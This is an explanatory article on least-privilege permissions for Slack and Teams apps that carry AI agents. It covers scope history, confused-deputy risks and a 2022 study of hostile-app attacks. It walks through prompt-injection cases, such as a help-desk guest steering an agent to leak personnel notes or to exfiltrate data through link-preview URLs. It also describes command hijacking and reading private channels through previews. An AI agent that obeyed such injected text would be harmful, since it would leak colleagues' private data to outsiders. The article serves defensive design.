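# Least-privilege permissions for AI agents in Slack and other chat platforms

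## How a chat app gets permission to read and write, and why an AI agent changes the risk

Slack is a workplace messaging service. A company that uses it has a workspace, where employees write to each other in public channels (open to any full member), private channels (visible only to invited people) and direct messages. Microsoft Teams and a number of other platforms work in much the same way. All of them let outside software take part as an app, which might post a notice when a server fails or answer questions about holiday entitlement. A growing number of these apps contain an AI agent, a language model that chooses which operations to perform to fulfil a request.

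Chat platforms give apps permission to read and post through OAuth, a standard that lets a user or administrator give an app access to a service's data without sharing a password. The grant is a list of scopes, which are named permissions for types of data. For example, `channels:history` lets an app read messages in public channels. An app usually holds one grant for all the jobs it does, so a permission that a developer added for one job is available to every other job, and to anyone who finds a way to control what the app does.

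This fits poorly with least privilege, an old principle of computer security. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) states that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. The purpose was to reduce the number of possible interactions among privileged programs, and for a chat app these can be counted. Slack endorses the principle. Its developer guide, *Less Is More*, gives the example of an app that posts a daily summary to a channel. The app needs `chat:write`, the scope for posting messages, but doesn't need `channels:read`, the scope for listing channels.

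### One installation, from the link to the first request

Suppose a company wants an app that reads a private channel where engineers handle outages and posts a summary of each incident elsewhere. The developer registers the app with Slack and gets a public client ID and a client secret. The developer then chooses two scopes, `groups:history` to read private channels and `chat:write` to post. Slack's *Legacy OAuth scopes* explains the naming pattern, which puts the object before the class of action on it. Here, "groups" means private channels and "history" means a message archive.

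Slack's *Installing via OAuth authorization code flow* describes the rest of the process, which begins with a link to Slack's authorization page. The link contains the client ID, the scopes for the app's own account and, in a separate field, any scopes for acting as a person. It can also include the address on the developer's server where Slack should send the user back. Slack then shows the requested scopes on a consent screen. By default, any workspace member can agree to them, although Slack advises administrators to require their own approval first.

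Once the user agrees, Slack sends the browser back to the developer's address with a temporary code that expires after ten minutes. If the developer included a check value called `state` in the original link, the app's server compares it with the value that comes back and treats a mismatch as a forgery. The server then sends Slack the code and the app's client secret, and Slack issues a token. Because Slack requires both, a thief who intercepts only the code cannot get a token.

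Slack's reply contains the token, its scopes, and identifiers for the app, the workspace and the bot user, the account under which the app appears among the members. The app then includes the token in the header of each request. To read the incident channel, it calls a method that requires only the token and the channel's ID, according to Slack's *conversations.history method*. If the token lacks the scope for that type of channel, Slack returns the error `missing_scope`. If the token has the scope but the bot has not joined the channel, a runtime check produces `not_in_channel`. Otherwise Slack returns the messages. The request doesn't identify which of the app's features the messages are for.

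The grant can easily outlast its original purpose. The token does not expire unless the developer turns on token rotation. When the developer adds a feature and sends a user through the process again, Slack adds the new scopes to those already on the token, and the only way to remove a scope is to revoke the whole token. Developers can mark some scopes as optional so that users can decline them. Slack expects the app to hide any feature that depends on a declined scope, so the link between scope and feature is in the app's own code. When a developer submits an app to Slack's Marketplace, Slack requires a written justification connecting every scope to a working feature, and reviewers read each one, but the token the app later receives contains only the scopes.

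### Whose access the token carries

The token in this example is a bot token, which lets an app act as itself. An app may also hold user tokens, each of which lets it act as a particular person, and a single installation can return one of each. *Bot and user tokens explained* (Ussery, 2026) shows the difference with `chat:write`, a permission that both kinds of token can have. The app's messages appear under its own name when it posts with its bot token and under the person's name when it posts with a user token.

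The choice of token matters more for reading. With the right history scopes, a bot token can read any conversation the bot belongs to, while a user token can read every private conversation the person belongs to and all public channels. An app with a user token can therefore read a channel nobody invited it to, and the channel's member list won't show that it has access. Ussery recommends bot tokens for most purposes and user tokens only where a feature needs a person's identity or access.

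With either token, whoever approves the installation grants access to a type of data, such as private channels, rather than to specific channels. Slack describes its *groups:history scope* as covering messages in "private channels that your Slack app has been added to", and its *channels:history scope* has parallel wording for public ones. The bot may not yet belong to any channel when the installation is approved, and other people later determine which channels it can read by inviting it. If a personnel manager invites the bot into a private channel about staff complaints a year later, the app can read that channel under the original grant, and no new consent screen appears because the type of data is the same.

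Slack limits some permissions to a particular channel or task. An incoming webhook is an address that lets an app post to only one channel. A workflow token serves a single step of an automated routine and expires after at most fifteen minutes. According to Slack's *Tokens*, this token can reach a private channel that the bot has not joined, but only if the person who started the routine is a member of that channel and either started the routine there or picked the channel in a form. An ordinary bot token is not limited to the current task. A company that wants such a limit must add one separately, for instance with an allowlist of the only channels an app may read or post in.

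### One grant and several features

Adding permissions to a program that already does something else caused trouble before chat apps existed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler, a program that translates source code, at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. Tymshare later wanted statistics on how people used the programming language, so it gave the compiler permission to write in its home directory, which held both the statistics file and the billing records. A user who had learned the billing file's name gave it as the destination for debugging output. The compiler had permission to write there, so the operating system allowed the write, and the billing information was lost.

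Hardy called such a program a confused deputy, a term still used for a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. The compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who ran it, and could not tell the operating system which one it was relying on for a given file. According to Hardy, the code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its author finished it and became wrong when Tymshare added a permission for collecting statistics. To notice this, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

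A Slack app is in the same position as the compiler when its developer adds `groups:history` for a second feature. Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of complete mediation, as reproduced in the course page *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles*, requires the system to check authority at every access to every object. Slack does check every request, but it uses only the token and the channel, which are the same whichever feature made the request.

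A small calculation shows how fast the problem grows. Let feature i read from a set of places Rᵢ and write to a set of places Wᵢ. If every feature runs as a separate app, with its own token, its own channel memberships and its own model session, data can pass only along the pairs in each Rᵢ × Wᵢ, where the cross stands for every pairing of a source in the one set with a destination in the other. If the features share one app identity, the token permits every pair in

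(R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ … ∪ Rₙ) × (W₁ ∪ W₂ ∪ … ∪ Wₙ).

A company might have three chat features, each of which reads one channel and posts to another, with no channel shared between features. The first reads the engineers' incident channel and posts summaries for managers. The second, a personnel assistant, reads case notes in a private channel and posts reminders to another that only personnel staff can see. The third is a help desk open to guests, who are people from outside the company with access to a few channels. It reads their questions and posts answers.

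| Source | Managers' summaries | Personnel reminders | Help desk answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | intended | extra | extra |
| Personnel case notes | extra | intended | extra |
| Guests' questions | extra | extra | intended |

If the three features run under separate identities, they allow three flows, the ones on the diagonal. If they share one identity, they allow 3 × 3 = 9. One of the six extra flows runs from the personnel case notes to the help desk, where guests can read what the app posts. In general, n features of this simple kind allow n flows under separate identities and n² under a shared one. Adding a fourth feature to the shared identity would raise the total from 9 to 16, and the company would need only one of the seven new flows.

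The count is an upper limit on direct flows, and it depends on the layout. If all the features read and write in the same places, sharing an identity adds no flows. If one feature posts where another reads, data can travel in two hops even between separate apps. The model sessions must also be separate, because an agent that holds three tokens at once can read with one and post with another, which brings back all nine flows. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026), a study of AI workflows in healthcare, found a similar problem. Its baseline design passed patient, hospital and X-ray data to one agent, so a single successful attack put all of it at risk. Dividing the data among agents limited what any one attack could reach, but the divided design remained open to attack when an agent had loose access to outside services. The study concludes that splitting the logic is insufficient without strict limits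 on each agent's tools.

### Why a language model makes the extra flows matter

In a conventional app the six extra flows are mostly theoretical. The developer wrote one routine that reads the incident channel and posts to the managers' channel, and another for the help desk, with the channel IDs fixed in the code or its settings. The second routine handles the text of a guest's question as data, and it will not open the personnel channel whatever the guest writes, because the developer gave it no instruction to do so. Data can cross over only through a programming error, a stolen token, or some input that selects a source or destination, as the file name did at Tymshare.

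An agent has such an input by design. Its developer provides tools, each for a single operation such as "search messages" or "send message", and the model decides which tool to call and which channel to name based on the text it is given. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for AI applications to call tools on a server. Kemple, in *Data & security best practices for agentic Slack apps*, describes an MCP server for Slack's end users that acts on a person's behalf from applications such as Claude Desktop and ChatGPT, once that person has signed in. For these MCP connections, Slack offers a version of the installation process that issues only user tokens. The agent can then read whatever the person can read, within the scopes on the token.

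Prompt injection happens when an AI model follows text in the material it reads as if that text were an instruction from its user. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) traces the weakness to developers putting their own instructions and other people's data into one stretch of natural language, with no reliable way to keep the two apart. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls the problem attribution confusion, because an email that contains an order reaches the model in the same context as the user's request to summarise the inbox. Hardy's compiler had a similar problem, but it accepted a destination from one field on a command line, whereas an agent may accept one from any sentence it reads.

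The most widely used account of when prompt injection leads to theft comes from Willison (2025), who coined the term. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* lists three conditions: the agent has access to private data, it reads text that an attacker can influence, and it can send information out. Theft requires all three, because without private data there is nothing worth stealing, without untrusted text the attacker cannot instruct the agent, and without a way to send information out the agent cannot pass the data on.

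In the example of the three features, no single app meets all the conditions. The help desk reads strangers' text and writes where strangers can see, but holds nothing confidential. The personnel assistant holds confidential notes, but only personnel staff write to it or read its reminders (as long as nobody pastes a stranger's email into the case notes). If the two share one identity, that identity meets all the conditions. A guest can then post a question that contains an instruction. The model reads the question and calls the channel-reading tool on the personnel channel. Slack confirms that the app has the required scope and belongs to the channel, then returns the notes. The model posts them as an answer on the help desk, where it also has permission to write, and the guest reads them.

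*ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying autonomous agents, describes prompt injection under these three conditions as an authorization bypass. Its example is OpenClaw, an open-source assistant whose tools run with full privileges on the user's machine. The term is slightly misleading for a chat app, because the grant allows every request and the attack bypasses none of Slack's checks. Whoever approved the grant assumed that the app would use each permission only for the feature that needed it, and that assumption proved wrong.

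Private data can also leave the company through a link preview, the title and image that a chat platform shows for a posted link. Creating a preview is also called unfurling. Slack's servers fetch the address to produce the preview, and by default they do so for links from apps as well as from people, according to Slack's *Unfurling links in messages*. A web address can contain data. An injected instruction could lead the model to put part of a private message into an address on the attacker's server and post that address anywhere in Slack. The fetch would then deliver the data to the attacker's log without anyone clicking the link. Slack notes that its preview robot retrieves as little of a page as it can, but this doesn't prevent the leak because the request itself carries the data. Slack therefore advises developers to turn previews off for messages that may contain links written by a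 model, and to block addresses outside an approved list of domains.

Previews also add an outside server to every Wᵢ, which gives the three separate apps 6 flows in total instead of 3, and the shared app 12 instead of 9. Separate identities would still keep the personnel notes away from a model that reads guests' questions, but they would not prevent the personnel assistant from sending data to an outside server. One hostile paragraph in a pasted email might be enough to make it do so.

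How often models obey such text varies a good deal with the model and the setting. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark published in October, tested agents from several model families without defences. On average, a judging model counted 19.6% of the attacked runs as compromised, and a rule-based check counted 15.4%. The older GPT-5 often treated an injected instruction as a legitimate first step in the job, and it completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs. A user may therefore get a good answer and no sign that the agent did anything else.

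Some newer agents resist prompt injection far better. Willison, in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, reports a test that Anthropic commissioned from the firm Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models. The models ran in the auto mode of Claude Code, a programming agent, where software instead of a person approves most actions. Willison asked for more independent confirmation and doubted that auto mode could stop a malicious software package that comes with routine-looking set-up instructions. The result may also carry over poorly to a help desk, where the agent's ordinary work is doing what strangers' messages ask, which makes an injection harder to tell from a legitimate request.

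Human approval seems a weak substitute. In a study that Anthropic published with those results, 1,053 paid testers each saw one plainly dangerous command among their permission prompts, and only 13.6% refused it. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ChatGPT users in June 2026, restricts the outbound requests that could carry data away but does not block the injected text itself. Willison welcomed it because its limits are fixed rules that no text can persuade a model to ignore. After the Claude results, he still preferred to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

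## Slack's permission design: one broad bot scope, a trial of per-channel grants, and today's scopes

In classic apps, which Slack launched in November 2015, every bot token had a single scope, `bot`, that granted a fixed bundle of permissions. Slack then ran a trial in which a user could give an app access to a single channel. It later replaced the bundle with separate named scopes, so a developer can now give a bot just `groups:history` and `chat:write`, as in the incident app described earlier.

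### One scope for every bot

According to Slack's *Legacy* page on OAuth permissions, the `bot` scope let an app call part of the Web API (the methods for reading or changing things in Slack), receive certain event notifications, and connect to the Real Time Messaging API. Slack's *Migrating classic apps* describes this live feed as "undiscerning" compared with the newer event service, which delivers only the types of event an app has scopes for. A classic bot could also post in any public channel without joining it and change the name and icon on its messages, according to Slack's guide to the differences between old and new apps.

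Few apps needed all of these permissions. An app that collected lunch orders could also look up remote files, which are records of documents stored outside Slack. Slack's *remote_files:read scope* page lists legacy bot tokens among the token types that work with this permission. The migration guide gives remote files as an example of something apps rarely need, and acknowledges that such surplus permissions "caused some problems".

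Developers could request other scopes during installation, but these applied to the user token and had no effect on an older bot token, according to Slack's *token types* page. A developer who wanted something narrower than `bot` therefore had to have the app act as the person who installed it. The app then had fewer kinds of permission, but each one extended to whatever that person could see.

### A trial of grants for single channels

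Slack opened a developer preview of workspace apps, a new type of app, in August 2017 (Slack, *2017 shortform changelog entries*, 2017). These apps used a token attached to the workspace instead of to a bot or a person. In GoTranscript's *Slack SPEC*, a transcript of Slack's first developer conference in 2018, a senior Slack engineer explained why Slack introduced them. Classic apps stopped working when the employee who installed them left. They also had to get access from users one at a time, or ask for "all-encompassing permissions that an admin is unlikely to approve". A workspace app's access depended on the conversation instead. If a user invited GitHub's app to a development channel, the app could post notifications there.

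Slack's *OAuth flow changes for workspace token preview apps*, from April 2018, gives the technical details. As it does today, Slack responded to an approved installation with a token and its scopes, but it grouped the scopes by resource type, such as public channels, private channels and direct messages. In the sample response, the public channel group contains `channels:history`, `channels:read` and `chat:write`, while the private channel group contains only `chat:write`. Slack notes that the user had granted access to only one public channel, which the sample response does not identify.

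A developer whose app needed only one channel could add `single_channel=true` to the authorization link. Slack then asked the user to choose a channel and approve the requested scopes for that channel alone, and included the channel's ID in its reply. The developer could add another channel to the same app by sending the user through the process again. Slack recommended this option for apps that were replacing an incoming webhook.

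The preview kept scopes and channels in two lists, and an app could retrieve each with its own method. Slack wrote in its description of the scope list, "All scopes apply to all resources." Every scope in a grant therefore applied to every channel in it, so a grant could not limit an app to reading in one channel and posting in another.

Suppose the incident app reads the engineers' public channel and posts summaries in the managers' channel. It needs `channels:history` only in the first and `chat:write` only in the second. The grant applies both scopes to both channels, so the app gets four powers, twice as many as it needs.

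| Channel | Read messages | Post messages |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers' incident channel | needed | extra |
| Managers' summary channel | extra | needed |

Together, the extra powers let information flow in the wrong direction, from the managers to the engineers. If the managers discuss in their channel whom to blame for an outage, an injected instruction could lead the agent to read the discussion and post it to the engineers.

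Sorting scopes by channel type made a difference only when the two channels were of different types. If the engineers' channel is private and the managers' channel is public, the app needs `groups:history`, which doesn't cover public channels, so it can't read the managers' discussion and pass it to the engineers. It probably keeps the other extra power, posting in the engineers' channel, because `chat:write` isn't specific to a type and Slack's sample lists it for every kind of conversation.

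In June 2018 Slack weakened this separation by giving workspace apps three scopes, `conversations:history`, `conversations:read` and `conversations:write`, each covering public channels, private channels and direct messages. It told developers to stop requesting the older, type-specific scopes. Slack reasoned that developers no longer had to think about conversation types because access in the preview depended on the particular resources awarded to an app. However, the change meant that an app with access to one private and one public channel could again read both.

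Even so, the preview had a security advantage because Slack itself enforced what amounted to a channel allowlist. An app with a grant for two channels could not reach a third, regardless of its model's output. Administrators could give up this protection for convenience. The engineer at the conference demonstrated a one-step installation that covered all public channels across a large company's workspaces.

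A developer who wanted only these two permissions would have had to register two apps, one that only read the engineers' channel and one that only posted in the managers' channel. Today one app can do both, with a history scope to read the engineers' channel and an incoming webhook to post in the managers' channel. Without `chat:write`, it can't post in the engineers' channel, and it can't read the managers' channel as long as nobody adds its bot there.

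### Why the trial ended

At the time of the conference, Slack planned a general release of workspace apps for autumn 2018, but it closed the preview that October. Slack (2018) announced in its changelog that it would separate the components of workspace apps and apply them in phases to existing and new apps. Existing workspace apps kept working until 24 August 2021. Slack's retirement notice, *Goodbye, workspace apps*, describes them as part of a brief preview that the company "elected to not fully release".

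Slack does not explain in either notice why it dropped per-channel grants. It kept other parts of the preview. RubyDoc.info's *Module* page for a Slack programming library reproduces a promise to bring "fan-favorite features" to classic apps, and names token rotation and the Conversations API, a single set of methods for all channel types. Modern bots also keep working after the person who installed them leaves, as workspace apps did.

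The most likely explanation is the work of moving everyone to a new kind of app, though this is an inference. When a developer at the conference asked how to convert an existing app, the Slack engineer had no good answer yet. Applying the components to existing apps would have avoided some of that work. Technical failure seems less likely, at least for developers. Brandon Keepers, who worked on GitHub's workspace app, told the same audience that his team had no problems building it and liked being able to invite it to specific channels.

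GitHub nevertheless had to build another version. GitHub (2021) told users to upgrade before the old app stopped working that July. JetBrains, which makes software for programmers, had also built a new version of its YouTrack app when Slack abandoned workspace tokens. In its *Action Required* notice, JetBrains asked users to install the new app beside the old one and warned that existing notifications would not carry over.

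### Named scopes and channel invitations

Slack's next design split the `bot` scope into separate permissions by type of data and action, and no longer granted access channel by channel. *Introducing a dramatically upgraded Slack app toolkit* (Elliott, 2019) announced an open beta of these granular permissions in October 2019. Slack released them on 22 January 2020, according to *Moving to granular permission scopes*, a customer guide from Workato, which sells workflow automation.

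In Workato's guide, customers replace the `bot` scope for Workato's own bot with eleven named scopes, including `chat:write`, `files:read` and `im:history`, the last of which covers direct messages with the bot. The list has no history scope for channels, so the bot cannot retrieve a channel's past messages even where it is a member. To add a feature that summarised channels, the developer would have to request a new scope, and the approver would see the request.

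The scope names follow the resource-and-action pattern described earlier, but Slack removed the suffix that showed whose name an action would appear under, so `chat:write:bot` and `chat:write:user` both became `chat:write`. This change also came from the preview, since Slack (2018) had already made a similar one for workspace apps.

Slack replaced per-channel grants with channel invitations. In its retirement notice, Slack refers developers who want users to choose an app's channels to the ordinary process of inviting a member to a conversation. Slack writes that a modern app "isn't granted to specific resources like channels and users". Microsoft Teams, by contrast, has a form of consent that covers one team or chat.

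Inviting the incident app to its two channels gives it the same four powers as the preview did. Its bot must join both to do its job, unless it posts by another route, and its scopes then apply in both. Combining the three features from the earlier example in one app could also allow more than the nine flows counted there, because that count included only the channels each feature was meant to read or post in. If the app belongs to all six channels and can read and post in them, data can pass from any channel to any of the other five, which makes 6 × 5 = 30 flows. Three separate apps with two channels each would allow two flows each, for a total of six.

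Some scopes let an app read or post in public channels without an invitation. `channels:join` lets an app add itself to any public channel, and with `channels:history` it can read the messages there. `chat:write.public` lets the app post in every public channel without joining, as all classic bots could. In a workspace with 400 public channels, adding that scope would let the incident app post in at least 400 places instead of two. Slack mentions `chat:write.public` and `channels:manage` as ways for bots to manage their own presence. `channels:manage` lets an app create channels and manage those it is in. Private channels are better protected because only a member can invite a bot into one.

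A company that relies on invitations as its allowlist should refuse `channels:join` and `chat:write.public`, or withhold the corresponding tools from the agent. Withholding the tools is weaker because the permissions stay on the token, so a later feature or someone who steals the token could still use them.

Slack also retired the preview's tools for tracking what an app could access. Workspace apps could call methods that listed their scopes and resources, and Slack notified them when a user added or removed a resource. The retirement notice lists no direct equivalents. Developers can check a modern app's scopes in a header that Slack attaches to each API response, but the header doesn't name any channels. Modern apps also can't ask for more permissions within a conversation, which workspace apps could do.

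### Classic apps still work

Slack has postponed the removal of the old `bot` scope three times. Its Marketplace stopped accepting new classic apps in December 2020 and has required granular permissions since May 2022. Slack (2024) then announced that developers could not create new classic apps anywhere from 4 June 2024. Slack's *Discontinuing support for legacy custom bots and classic apps* (2024) scheduled existing classic apps to stop working in September 2025. Slack moved this date to March 2026, then to May 2026, and in July 2025 to 16 November 2026, the date given in Slack's *Classic apps deprecation timeline adjustment* (2025).

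Slack paused that shutdown in December 2025, after feedback from customers and developers. *Classic apps deprecation paused* (2025) says that classic apps will continue to work "for the foreseeable future", and Slack's list of retirements gives their date as "On hold". Slack's guide to the differences between app types still carries the November 2026 warning, so a company that read only that page might conclude that its old bots had lost their access.

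Some workspaces may therefore still contain bots with the broad bot scope. An administrator can find them under the "Deprecations" tab in the workspace's settings. The broad scope matters most when a developer adds a language model to an old bot, because the model's tools can then use every permission the scope includes. Slack can't convert the tokens automatically for other workspaces, so moving to named scopes means reinstalling the app in each one.

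### Why the scopes stay coarse

Today's scopes are much finer than `bot` but still cover whole types of data, possibly because people struggle to understand a long list of permissions. Elliott conceded that it is "not always easy to understand what an app is requesting, or why", but treated this as an argument for more scopes, since a blanket permission conceals what an app can do. Slack made the same argument in its migration guide, calling the longer lists "more honest". At least for types of data, Slack accepted the longer lists, and in late 2025 it redesigned the consent page in two columns to make the details easier to read.

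The argument is stronger for channels. With five scopes and twenty channels, two separate lists have 25 entries, while deciding on each scope for each channel would take 100 decisions. This may be why the preview applied every scope to every channel, though Slack doesn't give that reason. It can't be why Slack abandoned the single-channel option, which required only one extra choice.

Another explanation is that nobody knows at installation which channels an app will need, because projects start and end and people create new channels for them. At the 2018 conference, a customer asked why an app could not be present in every channel, since staff would keep creating private channels and want the app there. The Slack engineer answered that people regard private channels and direct messages as privileged and should have to invite an app into them. But this uncertainty supports grants that can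 grow over time, which the preview already provided. Inviting an app into a channel also meets this need, and the person who invites it usually knows what the channel contains.

There is better evidence that asking for permissions again is a burden. When Atlassian moved its Confluence app to granular permissions, it told Slack administrators they had to upgrade their workspaces' permissions by a deadline. After the preview, members of each private channel had to invite the replacement bot themselves. Slack's repeated delays in retiring classic apps also suggest a burden, although the company mentions only "feedback" and some of the objections may have been to rewriting code.

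In these migrations, however, a customer had to approve an entire app again. A small request made when the permission is needed may be easier to accept. The Slack engineer expected users to be more likely to agree when a permission was "within the context of what they're trying to do", and Keepers reported that GitHub could start with minimal permissions and request more as users tried new features. Neither gave figures for how often users agreed. If requests are frequent, people may also begin to approve them without reading.

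If asking again is difficult, developers have a reason to request permissions before they need them. Slack requires every scope in a Marketplace app to serve a working feature, which suggests that some developers request scopes early. Its Marketplace reviewers also examine history scopes more closely, and they give extra scrutiny to apps that combine such broad scopes with AI. Finer scopes make premature requests easier to notice but don't remove the incentive to make them.

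Most Slack apps never go through that review. Elliott counted more than 1,800 apps in the Marketplace in 2019, compared with more than 500,000 custom apps in use during a typical week that September. A company that builds an agent for its own staff can give it every history scope from the start without having to tell Slack which feature needs them.

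## The 2022 security study of Slack and Microsoft Teams apps

In *Experimental Security Analysis of the App Model in Business Collaboration Platforms*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) tested whether the scopes and channel invitations that companies rely on limit what a misbehaving app can do in Slack and Microsoft Teams. The six researchers, then at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wrote hostile apps that sent instructions to other apps in a user's name, took over another app's commands, and read private channels without permission. They collected their data on apps in 2021, before AI agents were common on either platform, and some details have since changed.

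### Testing apps from the outside

Neither platform publishes its code, and developers run their apps on their own servers, so the researchers could not inspect the code of the platforms or the apps. They could only use apps the way an employee does, so they examined the ways an app can interact with people and other apps, looking for places where the platform checked too little or did not keep track of who had created something. They then tried to build an attack on each weakness they found.

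Chen and colleagues ran the attacks in private workspaces with no other members, installed one target app at a time, and never submitted a hostile app to either platform's directory. This protected other users, but it left open whether Slack's or Microsoft's reviewers would have caught the hostile apps. The researchers read the security guidelines for publishing apps and found no obvious rule that would have blocked these apps.

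In every attack, a user has already installed the malicious app and approved all the scopes it requested. The attacker might be an outsider who tricked the user with a copy of a familiar app, an employee who wants to read a channel they can't open, or someone who has taken over a legitimate app. The researchers assumed that the platform and the other apps had no programming errors, so the attacks exploit only the design of the permissions.

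### Two levels of permission

Chen and colleagues describe both platforms with a single model. At the first level is the scope, which the platform defines in advance for a type of data. At the second is a runtime check, which decides whether the app may reach one particular item of that type. For an app a and an item x, such as a message, the rule is

access(a, x) = scope(a, type of x) AND check(a, x).

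The study's main example is `groups:history`, which lets a Slack app read a private channel only after someone adds the app there, as with the incident app. In Teams at the time, users let an app read a message by mentioning the app in it. The runtime check makes up for fixed scopes, since the channels a company wants an app to read differ between workspaces and change over time.

The researchers found two faults in this design. The first was that some types of data had no runtime check. Slack checked whether an app had joined a public channel, but it could not limit whom the app messaged directly. In the formula, check(a, x) is always true for direct messages, so an app that needs to notify two people can write to anyone in the workspace. Chen and colleagues consider this a violation of least privilege.

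The second fault was that the platforms failed to track where objects came from. Teams, for instance, did not distinguish a message that a person typed from one that an app sent in that person's name. Complete mediation, the checking of every access, requires the platform to correctly identify the object and who is requesting it. If it gets either wrong, it can run its check correctly and still give the app access it should have denied.

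### Giving orders to another app

Many apps accept commands in chat. Bitbucket, a service for storing code, had a Teams app that would merge a pull request (a proposed change to the code) when a user messaged it to do so. The researchers' hostile app, which had permission to send messages in the user's name, sent this command and then confirmed it when Bitbucket's app asked for confirmation. If the code repository is public, an attacker can also submit the pull request, and so get their own code into the company's software. The user doesn't have to be logged in, and the hostile app can delete its messages afterwards.

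Two permissions made this possible: `Chat.ReadWrite` in Microsoft Graph, the API for Microsoft's business services, and `chat:write` on a user token in Slack. Both let an app write anywhere the user could, including in a direct conversation with another app's bot, and neither platform had a runtime check to restrict where the app wrote. An app that only needed to share files with a few colleagues could therefore also send instructions to the user's other apps.

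Bitbucket's app was a confused deputy in Hardy's sense, because it used its own authority over the code on behalf of anyone who could write to it as the user. Separate app identities don't prevent this, since the two apps already had different developers, tokens and scopes. The hostile app never had access to the code, but it could write where Bitbucket's app read. This is the two-hop route between separate apps described earlier.

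A hostile app could also use other target apps to send text outside the company. MailClark's Slack app emailed a user's channel messages to a list of outside guests, and Chatlio's passed them to visitors on the company's website. Even without posting a message, an app with permission to add reactions in the user's name could trigger an action on another service. For example, Ziri, a Slack app for Twitter, retweeted a linked post when the user added a Twitter emoji.

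Removing the hostile app didn't always end the attack. Slack still sent messages that the app had scheduled before its removal, and these could contain commands. In Teams, uninstalling an app removed the capabilities listed in its manifest, the file where a developer declares what the app needs, but not the Graph permissions, which belonged to the user's Microsoft account.

Developers of the receiving apps could protect them by accepting instructions only through buttons or slash commands (typed commands such as `/zoom`), which other apps can't trigger. Slack also marked messages that an app had sent on a user's behalf, so the receiving app could refuse them. However, some users want one app to instruct another, and the mark doesn't show whether the user intended a particular instruction.

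### Capturing another app's commands

All apps in a Slack workspace share one namespace for slash commands. If two apps register the same command, Slack sends it to the one installed most recently. An app with the `commands` scope could also rename its command later without notifying users or showing them a new consent screen.

The researchers installed an app with a harmless command and then renamed the command `/zoom`, which Zoom's app was already using. When a user typed `/zoom`, the hostile app started a meeting from the attacker's Zoom account and presented it as the user's, so participants did not know the attacker was running it. The same method worked with Google Calendar's command, and the hostile app could then ask the user to authorize access to their Google account.

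The `commands` scope in effect let an app take over any command in the workspace. Slack had no record of which app owned a command name, so it could not check new claims to that name.

Teams had a similar weakness in link previews, although it didn't let apps register slash commands. An app with the `messageHandlers` permission could register a web domain and add its own preview to links from that domain. If two apps registered the same domain, Teams showed the preview from the app the user had installed later. Slack avoided this problem by showing all the apps' previews side by side.

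### Reading private channels through a preview

The third attack bypassed a scope entirely. Every Slack message has its own link, which shows the message only to people with access to it. When a user posts one of these links in their conversation with themselves, Slack adds a preview of up to 8,001 characters of the message.

The hostile app had no `groups:history`. Instead it held `chat:write` and `im:history` on a user token, so it could post in the user's conversation with themselves and read what was there. The data moved in three steps:

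1. The app posted the address of a private-channel message in that conversation.
2. Slack confirmed that the user could see the linked message and copied its text into the preview.
3. The app read the preview as part of a direct message, which `im:history` allowed.

The app needed channel and message identifiers to build the addresses. It could get these through `groups:read`, a scope that covers details about private channels but not their contents. By repeating the steps, it could follow every private channel the user belonged to. The other members had never approved the app and would not find it in the member list.

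Slack treated the private message as part of the direct message that contained it, so it checked the app's permission for the direct message but not for the original message. A bot could use the same method to read public channels that it had not joined and had no scope for.

A second version used pinned, starred or emoji-marked messages. An app with the write scope for one of these actions could mark a message it couldn't read, then use the matching read scope to get the message's full text. Neither version worked on Teams, where the features were missing or unavailable to apps.

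### How many apps had the permissions

To estimate how common the risks were, the researchers collected the published permissions of 2,460 Slack apps in April 2021 and 1,304 Teams apps that November.

| Attack | Apps with the permission to attack | Apps open to attack |
|---|---|---|
| Giving orders to another app, Slack | 563 (23%) | 1,493 (61%) |
| Giving orders to another app, Teams | not known | 427 (33%) |
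| Capturing commands, Slack | 1,266 (51%) | 1,266 (51%) |
| Capturing link previews, Teams | 77 (6%) | not counted |
| Reading private channels, Slack | 11 | does not apply |

These figures are all estimates from app manifests and directory listings, and the 61% is a worst case. It includes every Slack app that requested at least one scope for reading, on the assumption that these apps receive events from the workspace and might act on them. Some may ignore messages from other apps or never do anything sensitive in response. The 33% for Teams is somewhat more reliable because it counts apps that accept text commands, but the researchers didn't attack all 427 of them. They couldn't count possible attackers on Teams because apps there request permission to act for a user separately, after installation.

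The researchers counted 563 Slack apps with at least one scope for writing as a user, and did not suggest that any of them was malicious. An attack also needs a suitable pair of apps in the same workspace, and counting apps in the directory can't establish whether a workspace has such a pair. The evidence that commands collide in practice is better, because 270 Slack apps had registered a command that another app also used. On Teams, 13 apps shared a domain with another app.

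The 11 apps in the last row are under 1% of the 1,640 that did not request `groups:history`, so the most serious flaw was also the one that the fewest listed apps could exploit. That low count offers little protection against someone who writes an app to exploit the flaw, because they can choose its scopes.

### The platforms' reply

Slack and Microsoft both confirmed that the attacks worked. But according to the paper, both companies said the attacks did not meet their definitions of a security vulnerability. They saw the workspace as a trusted environment, expected administrators to manage installations correctly, and believed an attacker would first have to deceive someone.

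Chen and colleagues wrote in an October 2022 summary that Slack had acknowledged the private-message issue but not the others. Earlence Fernandes, one of the researchers, told Higgins (2022) that Slack had paid a mid-level bounty for it, and that there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws. A Slack spokesperson said the outcomes were "highly unlikely to happen" because they required a user to install an unreviewed app from outside the directory, in an organisation without administrator controls. Microsoft declined to comment.

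Part of this reply is reasonable, because the attacker can't begin until someone installs the app, and requiring an administrator's approval blocks the easiest way to get it installed. When one app sent commands to another, the platform also did what the consent screen described, since the user had agreed to let the app send messages for them. The problem there is arguably an overly broad scope rather than a failure to enforce it. The private-message attack, however, got around a scope. When an app with only `im:history` requested a private channel directly, Slack refused and named `groups:history` as the missing scope, yet the app could get the same text through a preview.

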